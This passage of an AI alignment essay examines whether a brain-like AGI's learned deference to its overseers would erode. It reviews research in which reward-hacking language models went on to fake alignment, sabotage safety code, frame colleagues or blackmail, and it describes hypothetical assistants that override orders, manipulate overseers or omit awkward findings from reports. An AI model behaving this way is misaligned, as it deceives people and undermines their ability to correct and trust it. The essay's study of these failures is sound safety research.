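If designers can't trust training to produce the right desire before the freeze, they might insert it by hand. Byrnes outlined a plan of this kind in 2023 and called it mediocre. The AGI would first learn about the world until it had the concept "human flourishing". The designers would then find the pattern of activity in its network that represented this concept, and edit the critic to give that pattern a very high value. After that, they would either stop all value updates or, more realistically, let them continue but prevent this desire from ever fading and any other from becoming comparably strong.

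John Wentworth had proposed something similar in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), subtitled "Just Retarget the Search". He had noticed people saying that their complicated alignment plans would work much better with great interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside a network. He suggested using such tools to align the AI directly. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* breaks his proposal into steps. The designers find the AI's internal concept for their target, such as corrigibility, find the process that searches for plans, and rewire the search to aim at the concept. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be separate learned structures in a brain-like AGI, so there would be an obvious place to make the edit. Wentworth expects a single structure that contains both.

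In the worked example, if the code held Q(defer) at 1 and kept Q(override) well below it, no number of conflict cases would change the assistant's preference.

Corrigibility is a harder target than human flourishing, for a reason Byrnes gave in 2023. Designers could look for "human flourishing" by playing videos to the AGI and recording which neurons respond when someone says the phrase. To find "I am being corrigible", they would have to observe the AGI when it was sincerely corrigible, but an AGI that was only pretending would behave the same way. To tell the difference, they would already need most of a method for measuring corrigibility.

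### A fixed value on a changing concept

Byrnes has grown more pessimistic about his plan since 2023. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the main reason as *concept extrapolation*, in which a learned concept comes to apply to situations unlike those it was learned in. A concept such as "corrigibility" is a loose bundle of associations in the world-model, and those associations change as the AGI learns and thinks. Designers can freeze the value attached to the concept, but its associations will keep changing unless they stop the AGI from learning.

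Suppose designers permanently set the value of "being helpful to my overseer" to 10, and the critic scores each plan by multiplying 10 by how well the plan matches that concept (all numbers here are invented). Early on, what the overseer asks for is nearly always what is good for her. When she tells the assistant to stop an analysis, stopping at once matches the concept at 0.9 and finishing first matches at 0.4. Stopping scores 9 and finishing scores 4, so the assistant stops. Two years later, it has learned that she regrets a third of her orders by the evening, and its concept of helpfulness now centres on what she will be glad of afterwards. The value is still 10, but stopping now matches at 0.6 and finishing at 0.8. Finishing scores 8 and stopping scores 6, so the assistant finishes. Its overseer would have to argue with it about what "helpful" means, because it has no factual error for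 her to correct, unlike the assistant that read the project log.

Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that values corrigibility and considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. If the fundamentalist is its overseer and has asked for help to feel less miserable, deconversion might do what they asked, tell them the truth as the AGI sees it, and leave them grateful. It would also change what they want, by a method they would have forbidden if the AGI had asked first. A corrigible assistant can ordinarily satisfy a request, be truthful and leave its overseer in charge at the same time. When these goals conflict, freezing the value of "corrigibility" doesn't settle which matters most.

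Future technology and new ideas could produce much stranger cases. Byrnes quotes the writer Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that losing faith in God is a fairly mild change in a person's picture of the world, since the self, other people and ordinary matter all remain. A picture containing only microscopic particles is much further from the old one, and it is harder to say what would count as an overseer or an order in it.

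A person faced with a strange moral case keeps thinking about it, consulting their innate social reactions, until they develop a feeling about it. An AGI with an inserted desire and no such instincts would have nothing to consult. Byrnes doesn't know what it would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing until a competitor overtook it. It might also abandon the confused old concept and build new ones, which would start with no value attached. It would then lose its deference, even though the value attached to the old concept, which was meant to preserve that deference, had not changed.

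He suspects that people underestimate this problem because of an illusion. Words like "flourishing" and "helpful" partly mean "good", so when people ask themselves whether an odd scenario counts as human flourishing, they are largely asking whether they like it. This makes the concept seem to extend sensibly to any case. The AGI would have the associations these words carry, but not the human reactions behind them.

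Readers were less worried. One pointed out that Claude Opus already reasons in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions it picked up in training. Another guessed that Claude 4 Opus would agree with Byrnes's considered moral judgements more closely than most people would. Byrnes had anticipated this objection in a footnote. He argued that a futuristic scenario isn't really new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, whereas today's world would have been new to an ancient Egyptian. The first reader replied that people might not pass that test either, since modern people fall far short of ancient Egyptian standards for worshipping Ra. This reader could think of only one fully general solution, which was to freeze both the values and the concepts they rest on. In a brain-like AGI, that would mean giving up continual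 learning. Byrnes later told the reader that he might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong". His main argument doesn't depend on it, because concepts can shift whether or not people expect them to.

Designers might try to insert a desire so precise that no discovery could make its meaning unclear. Byrnes associates this approach with Jeremy Gillen, who made the cargo-ship comparison, and calls it "not obviously doomed". But he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future an AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and also help protect the world from other AGIs. *The pointer resolution problem* also warns that a network's concepts for the things people care about could be very fuzzy. Some kinds of deference are fairly precise, such as "Halt when a message arrives with this cryptographic signature", which a freeze might preserve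 for a long time. But leaving overseers in effective control, which Christiano also counted as part of corrigibility, is about as fuzzy as flourishing.

People disagree about how bad the result would be. Some expect human extinction, and others expect an AGI that makes philosophical errors or goes wrong gradually. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failure but admits this is more of a "vibe" than an argument.

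### Counsel and manipulation

A corrigible AI can't disable its shutdown button or talk its overseer out of pressing it, but it can give her relevant information, and some of that information will change her mind. To stay corrigible, it therefore needs a concept of manipulation that survives everything else it learns. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) that this concept may not survive, because the ordinary distinction between advice and manipulation rests on a confused picture of human goals.

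In this picture, a person's will is an uncaused starting point. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press to what Bob wanted and say Bob manipulated him. If nobody lied, we trace it to what Ahmed wanted and stop. But Ahmed's wants have causes too, including his upbringing, his hormones and his latest conversation. The better an observer can predict him, the more arbitrary it seems to stop at his will. Byrnes suspects a very capable AGI would come to see people roughly as a programmer sees interface code, as something that responds predictably to whatever one does to it.

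He adds that whether people call influence "manipulation" depends partly on whether they approve of it. Those who are good at influencing others tend to call it counsel or inspiration, and the title of the well-known book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* uses "influence" rather than "manipulate". An AGI with a permanent aversion to "manipulation" could likewise steer its overseers wherever its other goals required and sincerely describe this as helpful advice.

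Several people replied with ways to draw a better distinction. Max Harms had earlier suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even facts can change what a person wants. Harms answered that he meant only what people want for its own sake. The AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plans, but it shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs to change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still has no idea how to give a brain-like AGI a motive that depends on such an abstract distinction.

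Another commenter proposed asking whether people would consider a change of opinion *legitimate*, meaning roughly that they would trust their later opinion over their present one. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they wouldn't trust that later desire. The commenter suggested training an AI to predict where a person's own slow, trustworthy deliberation would lead. Such an AI would welcome human feedback as information as long as it considered the feedback legitimate. The commenter granted that the AI might wrongly judge feedback illegitimate and resist it, so an overseer's power to correct the AI would depend on whether it considered her feedback legitimate.

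Wentworth argued that a natural form of non-manipulation must exist, because any general intelligence has to split problems into parts, and it couldn't get anything complicated done if the part working on one subproblem could overwrite the aims of the others. Byrnes doubted that minds are divided so neatly. Someone drying a wool sweater to wear out that evening, for example, keeps the larger goal in mind and so avoids a hot dryer, which would shrink the sweater. Byrnes thought the only lesson for AI was the obvious one, that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any idea that would bother her. If it upsets her anyway, it should feel bad and think about how to do better next time. An AI whose value updates had stopped could still keep her wishes in mind, but it couldn't come to dislike the kind of thing that had upset her.

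A more practical reply was that people can judge where to draw the line. The overseer could tell an instruction-following AI not to influence her in any way she would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. An AI fond of pink ponies would have to admit that it planned to describe possible futures in ways that made ponies sound wonderful, and she could forbid this. Another commenter expected a clever AI to steer her away from asking the question, or to arrange for someone else to ask it. The same worry applies to the assistant that asks permission to protect its deference, because it relies on the judgement of people it can influence. It might reduce the risk if the AI tried hard to make people understand the evidence, but didn't try to affect what they concluded from it, as one suggestion proposed.

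Oliver Habryka found that the essay helped explain why he expects corrigibility to fail for vastly superintelligent systems, which he thinks will need good values of their own. Byrnes's argument is weaker against more modest systems. It gives reasons to doubt that manipulation has an exact boundary, but many cases are far from any boundary. If the assistant tells its overseer that the shutdown button is broken when it isn't, it is manipulating her under every proposed definition. A slow shift through small, defensible pieces of advice is much harder to rule out.

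### Two dilemmas

By July 2026, Byrnes had condensed these problems into two dilemmas in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. One concerns visceral reactions, his term for an AGI's immediate sense that something is good or bad, honest or dishonest. The AGI learns these reactions from a source of correct answers built by its designers. If it keeps learning from that source, new technology or some other change will eventually create situations in which the answers no longer match what the designers intended. If it stops learning from it, its concepts will keep changing, and its old reactions will no longer mean what they used to.

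Value drift presents designers with a dilemma. If they lock in certain values, such as that torture is bad, they prevent moral growth and build an AGI that may break when technology and understanding change radically. If they don't, they can't predict what the AGI will want after those changes.

Byrnes says he kept rejecting one approach because of one side of a dilemma, then the next because of the other side. He decided that both dilemmas are facts of life that humanity would face even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he would mostly keep the updates going and leave values unlocked, as human societies already do. His preferred AGI would spend its time thinking and advising people, so some of the disruptive technology would arrive only after the AGI had started work on the problem. He admits that hard thinking about philosophy could upset the AGI's concepts even without new technology,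 and he relies on the AGI's own foresight to handle the remaining risks.

He also used to associate paused updates with human kindness, which made stopping more attractive, but he now thinks that pausing alone produces things more like phobias. Someone who is terrified of spiders may stay terrified through thousands of harmless encounters. Deference preserved by pausing updates could be similarly rigid. The assistant might halt at anything that resembled an order, including a forged one, and never learn to react differently.

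Continued updating suits Byrnes's preferred AGI better than a deferential one. He hopes to build its love of truth on an innate dislike of confusion. The AGI would be rewarded each time it cleared something up, so continued learning could keep renewing the desire. The research assistant's deference has no such support. If the updates continue and the rewards don't change, Q(defer) approaches 0.2. Foresight also helps the assistant less, because an honest AGI can protect its honesty without contradicting itself, whereas a corrigible one needs permission to protect its corrigibility.

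While value updates continue, overseers who notice a decline in the assistant's deference can still reverse it by raising the reward for deferring. After a complete freeze, they would have to edit the assistant's values by hand or restart value learning. They might accept the risk of a freeze for a system with a precisely defined stop signal and only a few months' work to do, since its concepts would have little time to change. Over decades of research, the assistant's understanding of people could change as much as its desires would have changed under continued updates, and its overseers would need a way to teach it again what deferring to them meant.

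## Evidence from animals, people and trained AI systems

Nobody has tested whether a brain-like AGI would keep deferring to its overseers, because none has been built. A good test would need a learner with a fixed reward function and a separate value function. Experimenters would train it to defer, then let it keep learning for a long time while some of its rewards favoured overriding its overseers.

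Animals and people learn from innate reward all their lives, and brain-like AGI would be modeled on their brains. But nobody can inspect their reward functions, and the best studies of them do not test anything much like obedience. Experimenters know exactly what they rewarded in language models, and several teams have trained a model to behave well and then to behave badly. However, language models are built differently from brain-like AGI, and the experiments are short.

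### Pigs that stopped banking their coins

Keller and Marian Breland ran a business that trained animals for zoos, trade fairs and television. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes cases in which a well-learned behavior deteriorated.

The Brelands taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually with one food reward for every four or five coins. At first a pig would carry each coin quickly and neatly. Over the following weeks it began to drop the coin, push it with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. In the end it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough to eat. The same thing happened with pig after pig. A raccoon that had learned to put coins in a box started rubbing them together instead, and did so more and more although this brought no food.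 Pigs root for food and raccoons rub and wash it, so the Brelands named the pattern *instinctive drift*.

A pig that took the coin straight to the bank would have eaten sooner, so TD learning should have strengthened the carrying, even though the trained disposition seemed to wear away under innate pressure. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) suggested that the pigs were more like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal for food. On this account, once the coin signalled food, it triggered the things pigs do with food. If so, innate behaviour intruded on a learned act, and the case is weak evidence about whether reward changed what the pig valued.

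A brain-like AGI would be open to the same problem only if its programmers built in hardwired actions, such as a reflex to investigate any surprising result, as well as hardwired rewards. Increasing its reward for deferring might then be useless. When the Brelands made their pigs hungrier, which should have made the food reward more valuable, the rooting got worse.

The Brelands' baseball chickens are a better warning for overseers, because their good behavior depended on the cage they worked in. They had learned to pull a loop that swung a small bat and knocked a ball across a model baseball field. When the Brelands removed the cage to photograph the exhibit, the chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball everywhere, although they had never been able to reach it before and had never received food for chasing it.

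The Brelands chose these examples from their failures, so the examples don't show how common the problem was. For one exhibit, they reported that about 20% of chickens failed to do what they had learned to do.

### A learned aversion that reversed overnight

A learned attraction or aversion can also change without any new learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever appeared in the wall, they would get a squirt of water in the mouth about three times as salty as the sea. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

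One night the researchers gave the rats injections that made their bodies crave salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt water. The rats ran to it on its first appearance, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats were much less drawn to the salt lever.

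Robinson and Berridge regard this as evidence against TD accounts of desire. If the rat had stored only one value for the lever, that value would have been negative on the morning of the test and would have risen only as the rat tasted salt in its new state. Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that, once they were short of salt, drank a bitter or sour liquid containing none because they had previously tasted that flavor mixed with salt.

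Byrnes's architecture could explain the result better than the TD rule alone. Its Thought Assessors predict particular things as well as overall reward. If one of them had learned to predict salt from the lever, the hardwired part of the brain could assign salt a new value as soon as the body ran short of it, without changing anything learned.

If an innate drive can change behavior without changing any learned value, stopping value updates may not be enough to protect deference. Suppose the research assistant's curiosity drive worked like an appetite and grew stronger the longer the assistant went without a puzzle. After a month of dull work, the assistant might give far less weight to an order to drop an interesting anomaly, even though its learned values were the same. Overseers who had tested it only when it had plenty of puzzles would have had no warning. The rats' changed preference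 largely disappeared once the need had passed, however, so it differs from the lasting drift that the erosion argument predicts.

### Old habits in a new room

In the worked example, each update overwrote part of the old value of deferring, and nothing of the original was left. Animals seem to keep more of what they first learned. When a reward stops, the behaviour it supported fades (*extinction*), but the behaviour can return in a different place (*renewal*).

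Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained 32 rats to press a lever for food in one chamber. They then withheld the food for four daily sessions, and the rats gradually stopped pressing. Half the rats had these sessions in the original chamber and half in another with a different smell, floor and wall pattern. Finally, each rat spent ten minutes in each chamber, still with no food.

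Rats that had given up in the second chamber pressed more than ten times as much when they returned to the first. The first chamber may have reminded them of food, but leaving the place where they had given up was enough to increase pressing. Rats that had both learned to press and given up in the first chamber pressed 67% more in the second, where they had never had a lever to press. All 32 rats pressed more outside the chamber where they had given up. In a further experiment, tripling the number of sessions without food reduced pressing overall but didn't noticeably weaken the renewal.

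The usual explanation is that extinction adds a second memory instead of erasing the first. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes the new memory as tied to its context and competing with the old one. It compares renewal to relapse in people who finish addiction treatment and go home to the places where they used to take drugs.

If a brain-like AGI learned in this way, it would matter a great deal where it unlearned a habit. Suppose a young assistant picks up the habit of overriding orders, and its trainers train it out in the laboratory. The habit could return when the assistant moves to a workplace, even if overriding orders has never been rewarded there. Now suppose the assistant learns to defer in the laboratory and to override orders at work. It might defer again whenever its overseers brought it back to the laboratory for a test, so the test would miss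 the problem. More hopefully, deference that had disappeared from daily behaviour might still be recoverable for the same reason.

These experiments are more relevant to the question than the Brelands' because they test what happens to a rewarded habit when the reward changes. But each lasted only a week or two, and none tested an old habit against a better-rewarded alternative.

### How much adults change

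People learn from reward for decades. If this always produced large drift, adults' values and personalities should be hard to recognise after ten or twenty years.

Researchers usually measure the stability of personality traits by correlating two surveys of the same people. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same place in the ranking and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 152 longitudinal studies and adjusted their results to an interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. So people's rankings do change, but mostly early in life.

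Research on values has found something similar, though with less data. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German surveys, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and one of a representative sample of the population, and found that values keep developing in adulthood, contrary to the consensus, but more slowly than in youth. The surveys ran for 18 and 26 years, while most other studies that followed the same adults lasted between three months and three years, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*.

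Many studies compare the values of people of different ages at a single time. In these studies, older people tend to care more about tradition and security and less about novelty and personal success. But *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out that such comparisons can't separate the effects of getting older from those of growing up in a different period.

These findings are enough to reject the strongest version of the erosion claim, which says that a creature that never stops learning from reward must keep changing a great deal. They are weaker evidence that a brain-like AGI would remain deferential.

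A high correlation can hide a change that everyone shares. If a thousand copies of the research assistant each lost half their deference, their ranking would not change, and the correlation between their deference before and after would be 1.

TD learning also predicts slow change in adulthood for a learner whose values have already caught up with its rewards. In the climbing example, the value of being on the wall rose by 1 on the first visit but by less than 0.05 on the thirtieth. The correlations would look the same whether a man of 50 with stable values had kept the ideals he was taught as a child or had lost them by 30 and been stable since.

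Adults whose rewards suddenly changed would be stronger evidence. The Dutch study of generations cites the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who names war, economic crisis, parenthood and retirement among the possible causes of value change in adults. If these events change people's values, part of the stability of adults' values comes from stable circumstances. People also choose many of those circumstances to suit their values, which the research assistant can't do.

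### Misalignment that spread from reward hacking

Researchers can deliberately reward a bad habit in a language model and observe what else changes. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *Reward hacking* is the usual name in this literature for specification gaming. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, through invented documents or its instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding environments, where the cheats worked.

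The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that the reward had never reinforced. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12% of trials, tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in conversations but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The idea behind the last, called *inoculation prompting*, is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to be the kind of system that breaks rules.

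This supports the claim in the erosion argument that most needed support, that a lesson learned from trivial rule-breaking will spread to serious matters. But the spread is less dependable than the original study might suggest. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute on four open-weight models. When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When information about the cheats came only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

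Misalignment followed much less consistently. Among the document-trained models that learned to cheat, the average misalignment score across the tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this came from a scenario in which the model could frame a colleague, which one small Olmo model did 65% of the time. The same model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. In another version of the experiment, the largest model ended up less misaligned than it started.

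The remedy didn't transfer cleanly either. A reader of the paper by Golechha and colleagues noted that a prompt inviting the model to cheat had produced the highest average misalignment. This seemed to contradict Anthropic's result, though the uncertainties were wide.

One small result in this replication is relevant to drift from unrelated learning. For comparison, the researchers gave one set of models the same training with the cheats disabled. The small Olmo model in this set still moved slightly towards misalignment, although it had not been rewarded for breaking a rule.

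### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

Anthropic's experiment started with a model that had no firm character. The experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) is closer to the research assistant's situation. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They used documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which another model scored each answer against the constitution. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

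In one experiment, models were rewarded for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without character training on a constitution, the share of these requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models that had the character training reached 60% by then, but the two kinds of model were about equal after 120 steps. Continuing to reward obedience to the constitution on other prompts held the share to 65%. The delay didn't depend on the constitution's rule against harm, because it was just as long in a model trained on a constitution without that rule.

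In the other experiment, the models trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The researchers tested them on problems they could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. The original model's cheating rate on one set of these problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Devoting roughly a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution didn't reduce cheating. Some of those questions were about not gaming a metric, but what the models learned from them in conversation didn't carry over to coding.

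The character-trained models kept more of their character outside the rewarded behaviour. After the same training, they still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks that could also be gamed. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on an honesty test, while the character-trained models hardly changed.

Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore their refusals.

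This resembles the assistant whose fixed value for helpfulness came to favour finishing its analysis first. The rule remained but applied to fewer cases. The resemblance is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused its answer. Still, overseers could watch for a system that starts finding exceptions to its rules, since it may be about to stop following them. The coding experiments were less encouraging. On the harder set of problems, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

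The researchers included two rules unrelated to safety because they were easy to measure. One was to prefer certain cheeses and the other was to favour America. The preference for America often faded during later training, even when nothing rewarded the opposite, while the preference for the cheeses mostly lasted. This looks more like interference, of which policy churn is the extreme case, than reward-directed drift, since the rewards gave no way to predict which preference would fade.

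This is a harsh test of erosion. Half of the prompts in the first experiment carried the cue under which harmful answers were rewarded, and every coding environment in the second allowed cheating, whereas the research assistant might meet a conflict case once a day among thousands of other experiences. The researchers also used a single fairly small model and ran the character training only once for each version of the constitution.

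OpenAI researchers had found more resistance a few months earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including honesty and corrigibility, in 5% of its reinforcement learning. The model outperformed one with ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit. They then trained it on examples of bad medical advice and measured how far its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, in comparison with a model that had not been through reinforcement learning.

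| Test | Fall in the comparison model | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about its goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model's medical advice got almost as bad as the comparison model's, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have limited the spread, since the comparison model had received none. Also, in the later training the model learned by copying examples, not from reward.

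Both studies suggest that training directly against a disposition overcomes it in the cases the training covers, and that a well-established character mainly limits how far the damage spreads. The research assistant would then lose its readiness to stop during rewarding analyses but keep some of its honesty and its reluctance to steal computers. That would be a real protection, but overseers may most want to interrupt a system when its work is most rewarding.

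### Later training with other aims

Much of a brain-like AGI's experience would neither reward nor penalize deference. Language model training is similar when developers teach good conduct first and mathematics and programming afterwards.

The results vary with how the conduct was taught. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems behaving well, and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. Both were then trained in reasoning, mathematics and programming, with no safety component. Afterwards they still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but when tested as agents they were indistinguishable from each other and from a model trained on neither set.

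Anthropic got a better result with documents about its own constitution and stories of admirable AI systems, which could cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19% (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

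Khursheed and colleagues review other work with equally mixed results. In one study, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when the model later learned other skills. In another, a small amount of conflicting data erased what a model had learned from documents about alignment. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that dispositions tended to last in earlier experiments because the later rewards didn't oppose them.

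### How much the learner remembers

Experimental results differ on how much stronger early training helps, and a model of learning suggests one possible reason. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that must choose between finishing its task and following a rule of conduct. The agent counts how often each choice has been rewarded and chooses each one in roughly that proportion. People first reward it for good conduct, and then it moves to an environment that rewards only finished tasks.

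Suppose the agent has had 1,000 experiences in which good conduct was rewarded. It will take about 1,000 experiences of the opposite kind before it is as likely to break the rule as to follow it. If it had begun with 10,000, it would take about 10,000. The protection from early training is therefore proportional to its length. In the research assistant's case, by contrast, a starting value ten times as high made the delay much less than ten times as long.

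The difference is in the learning rate. An agent that averages over its whole life gives each new experience less weight than the last. The assistant's learning rate never fell, so old experience faded quickly. Brennan and colleagues find the same weakness in agents with limited memory. If an agent remembers only its last 100 experiences, 50 bad ones bring it to the halfway point, however well its upbringing went. Their experiments with small neural networks also suggest that what a network retains affects how long its conduct lasts, though they don't claim that language models work the same way.

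Even with perfect memory, the agent breaks the rule about one time in five after 1,000 good experiences and 250 bad ones. A brain-like AGI's learning rate probably couldn't keep shrinking as this agent's does. Change slows in human adults, perhaps because brains reduce their learning rates with age, or perhaps only because adults' values already match their rewards.

### How language models differ from an actor-critic learner

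Language models in use ordinarily have no counterpart to a brain-like AGI's critic. Khursheed and colleagues trained theirs with GRPO, which has the model produce several answers to a prompt and strengthens those that score better than the group's average. Golechha and colleagues used a refinement of it. Neither method trains a value function. Any disposition the model acquires is spread through the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills.

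So these experiments can't show what would happen to a learned value for deferring as the actor and world-model changed. The researchers also couldn't freeze the model's values while leaving its beliefs free to change, which is the remedy Byrnes considers for brain-like AGI.

Language models can also fall back on what they learned in pretraining, when they imitate human writing. A brain-like AGI would have no such starting point. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models resist later training and tend to return to patterns learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues likewise think that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in their tests because its safety training hadn't covered such situations, and it reverted to what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Better pretraining documents can improve the patterns a model returns to.

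The last difference is time. In the first of Khursheed's experiments, reward overcame the model's earlier disposition within 120 training steps, and then the experiment ended. Language models are still better evidence than Byrnes allows on the narrow question of whether reward can overcome an earlier disposition, because both kinds of system share the basic mechanism of strengthening whatever scored well. They are much weaker evidence of how fast this would happen in a brain-like system, or whether the system would foresee it.

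### The missing experiment

On balance, the evidence suggests that learned values erode in situations where overriding them is regularly rewarded, and partly survive elsewhere. The language-model experiments are the main support for the first claim, because only they put a trained disposition in direct conflict with reward. The human studies suggest that a general collapse of values is far from inevitable, at least for a learner with human social drives in fairly steady surroundings. The animal work complicates both claims, because a disposition can vanish and return when the animal's location or bodily state changes, while the learning behind it survives.

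Researchers could test for this drift directly with present methods, at least on a small scale. They could build an agent with an actor, a world-model and a separate critic, perhaps in a simple gridworld like those Rubi Hudson has used to study corrigible goals. They would train the agent to stop on request, confirm that it did, and then let it keep learning for many times as long as the original training. In one group of agents, overriding the request would earn more reward than deferring in a known fraction of cases. In a second group it never would, so any loss of deference there would have to come from interference or changing concepts. A third group would face the same cases as the first, but with its critic frozen.

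The researchers should also remove the temptation afterwards. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes this kind of test to distinguish a stable disposition from a response that depends on something in the situation. The experimenter applies a sustained disturbance, removes it, and checks whether the system recovers in settings without the original prompt or reward cue. The test also needs a second system that behaves identically beforehand but learned that behaviour another way, such as by training on the cues that mark an evaluation. If the agent resumed stopping on request without any new reward for doing so, that would be the first direct evidence of a basin of attraction. Varying the length and strength of the disturbance would then show how wide the basin was.

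## Reward and learning rules that would change the answer

In the worked example, raising the reward for deferring from 0.2 to 1.2, above the reward of 1 for overriding, reversed the drift. So the outcome depends partly on the designers, who choose what the code rewards, when it gives rewards, and which learned values can change.

### A standing reward for deferring

The simplest choice is to reward deference more than overriding throughout the system's life. In the original example, the reward fell because the trainers who had praised the assistant moved on, so the reward has to come from a source that remains.

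The reward for deferring also has to come quickly. Suppose the assistant gets its 1 for overriding at once, but gets its 1.2 for deferring only when the overseer reviews the log. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the 1.2 is worth about 1.001 at the moment of choice if the wait is 18 steps, and 0.991 if it is 19. If a step lasts a minute and the overseer takes 20 minutes to thank the assistant for deferring, her delay trains it to override her.

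The right amount differs from order to order. In the earlier shutdown example, the system lost about ten times as much reward from a permanent shutdown as from ten steps of unrewarded work. A flat reward large enough to cover the shutdown would make trivial interruptions very attractive, so the assistant might start analyses it expected the overseer to halt.

The code must also detect deference. Checking whether the AI stopped within a second of a signed halt command is easier to program than checking whether it told its supervisor about a finding she won't like, so designers would probably leave the second judgement to a person.

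### Approval as the reward

Rewarding the system with that person's approval risks the flattery and manipulation that Byrnes expects. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* traces the flattery to how a learner assigns credit. Suppose an AGI gets reward when someone called Hugh approves. Only some of those occasions involve honesty, but Hugh expresses approval on all of them, so the AGI learns to value whatever makes him express it. The research assistant might learn to stop with a cheerful message and leave the awkward result out of its handover notes.

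If the code bases reward on Hugh's opinion a year later, a cheerful message matters less, but Hugh's future opinions matter more. The assistant could override him today and spend the year persuading him to agree.

This matters most for work that people can't check. Byrnes points out that specialists in AGI safety constantly disagree about which plans would work, so an AGI that wanted approval could get it for a plan that wouldn't work. The optimist in his dialogue answers that a flatterer can still be useful when people can check the results. People can easily check whether a program has halted, so approval might sustain obedience to a stop order. It would do much less to sustain the rest of corrigibility in Christiano's sense, such as keeping overseers informed.

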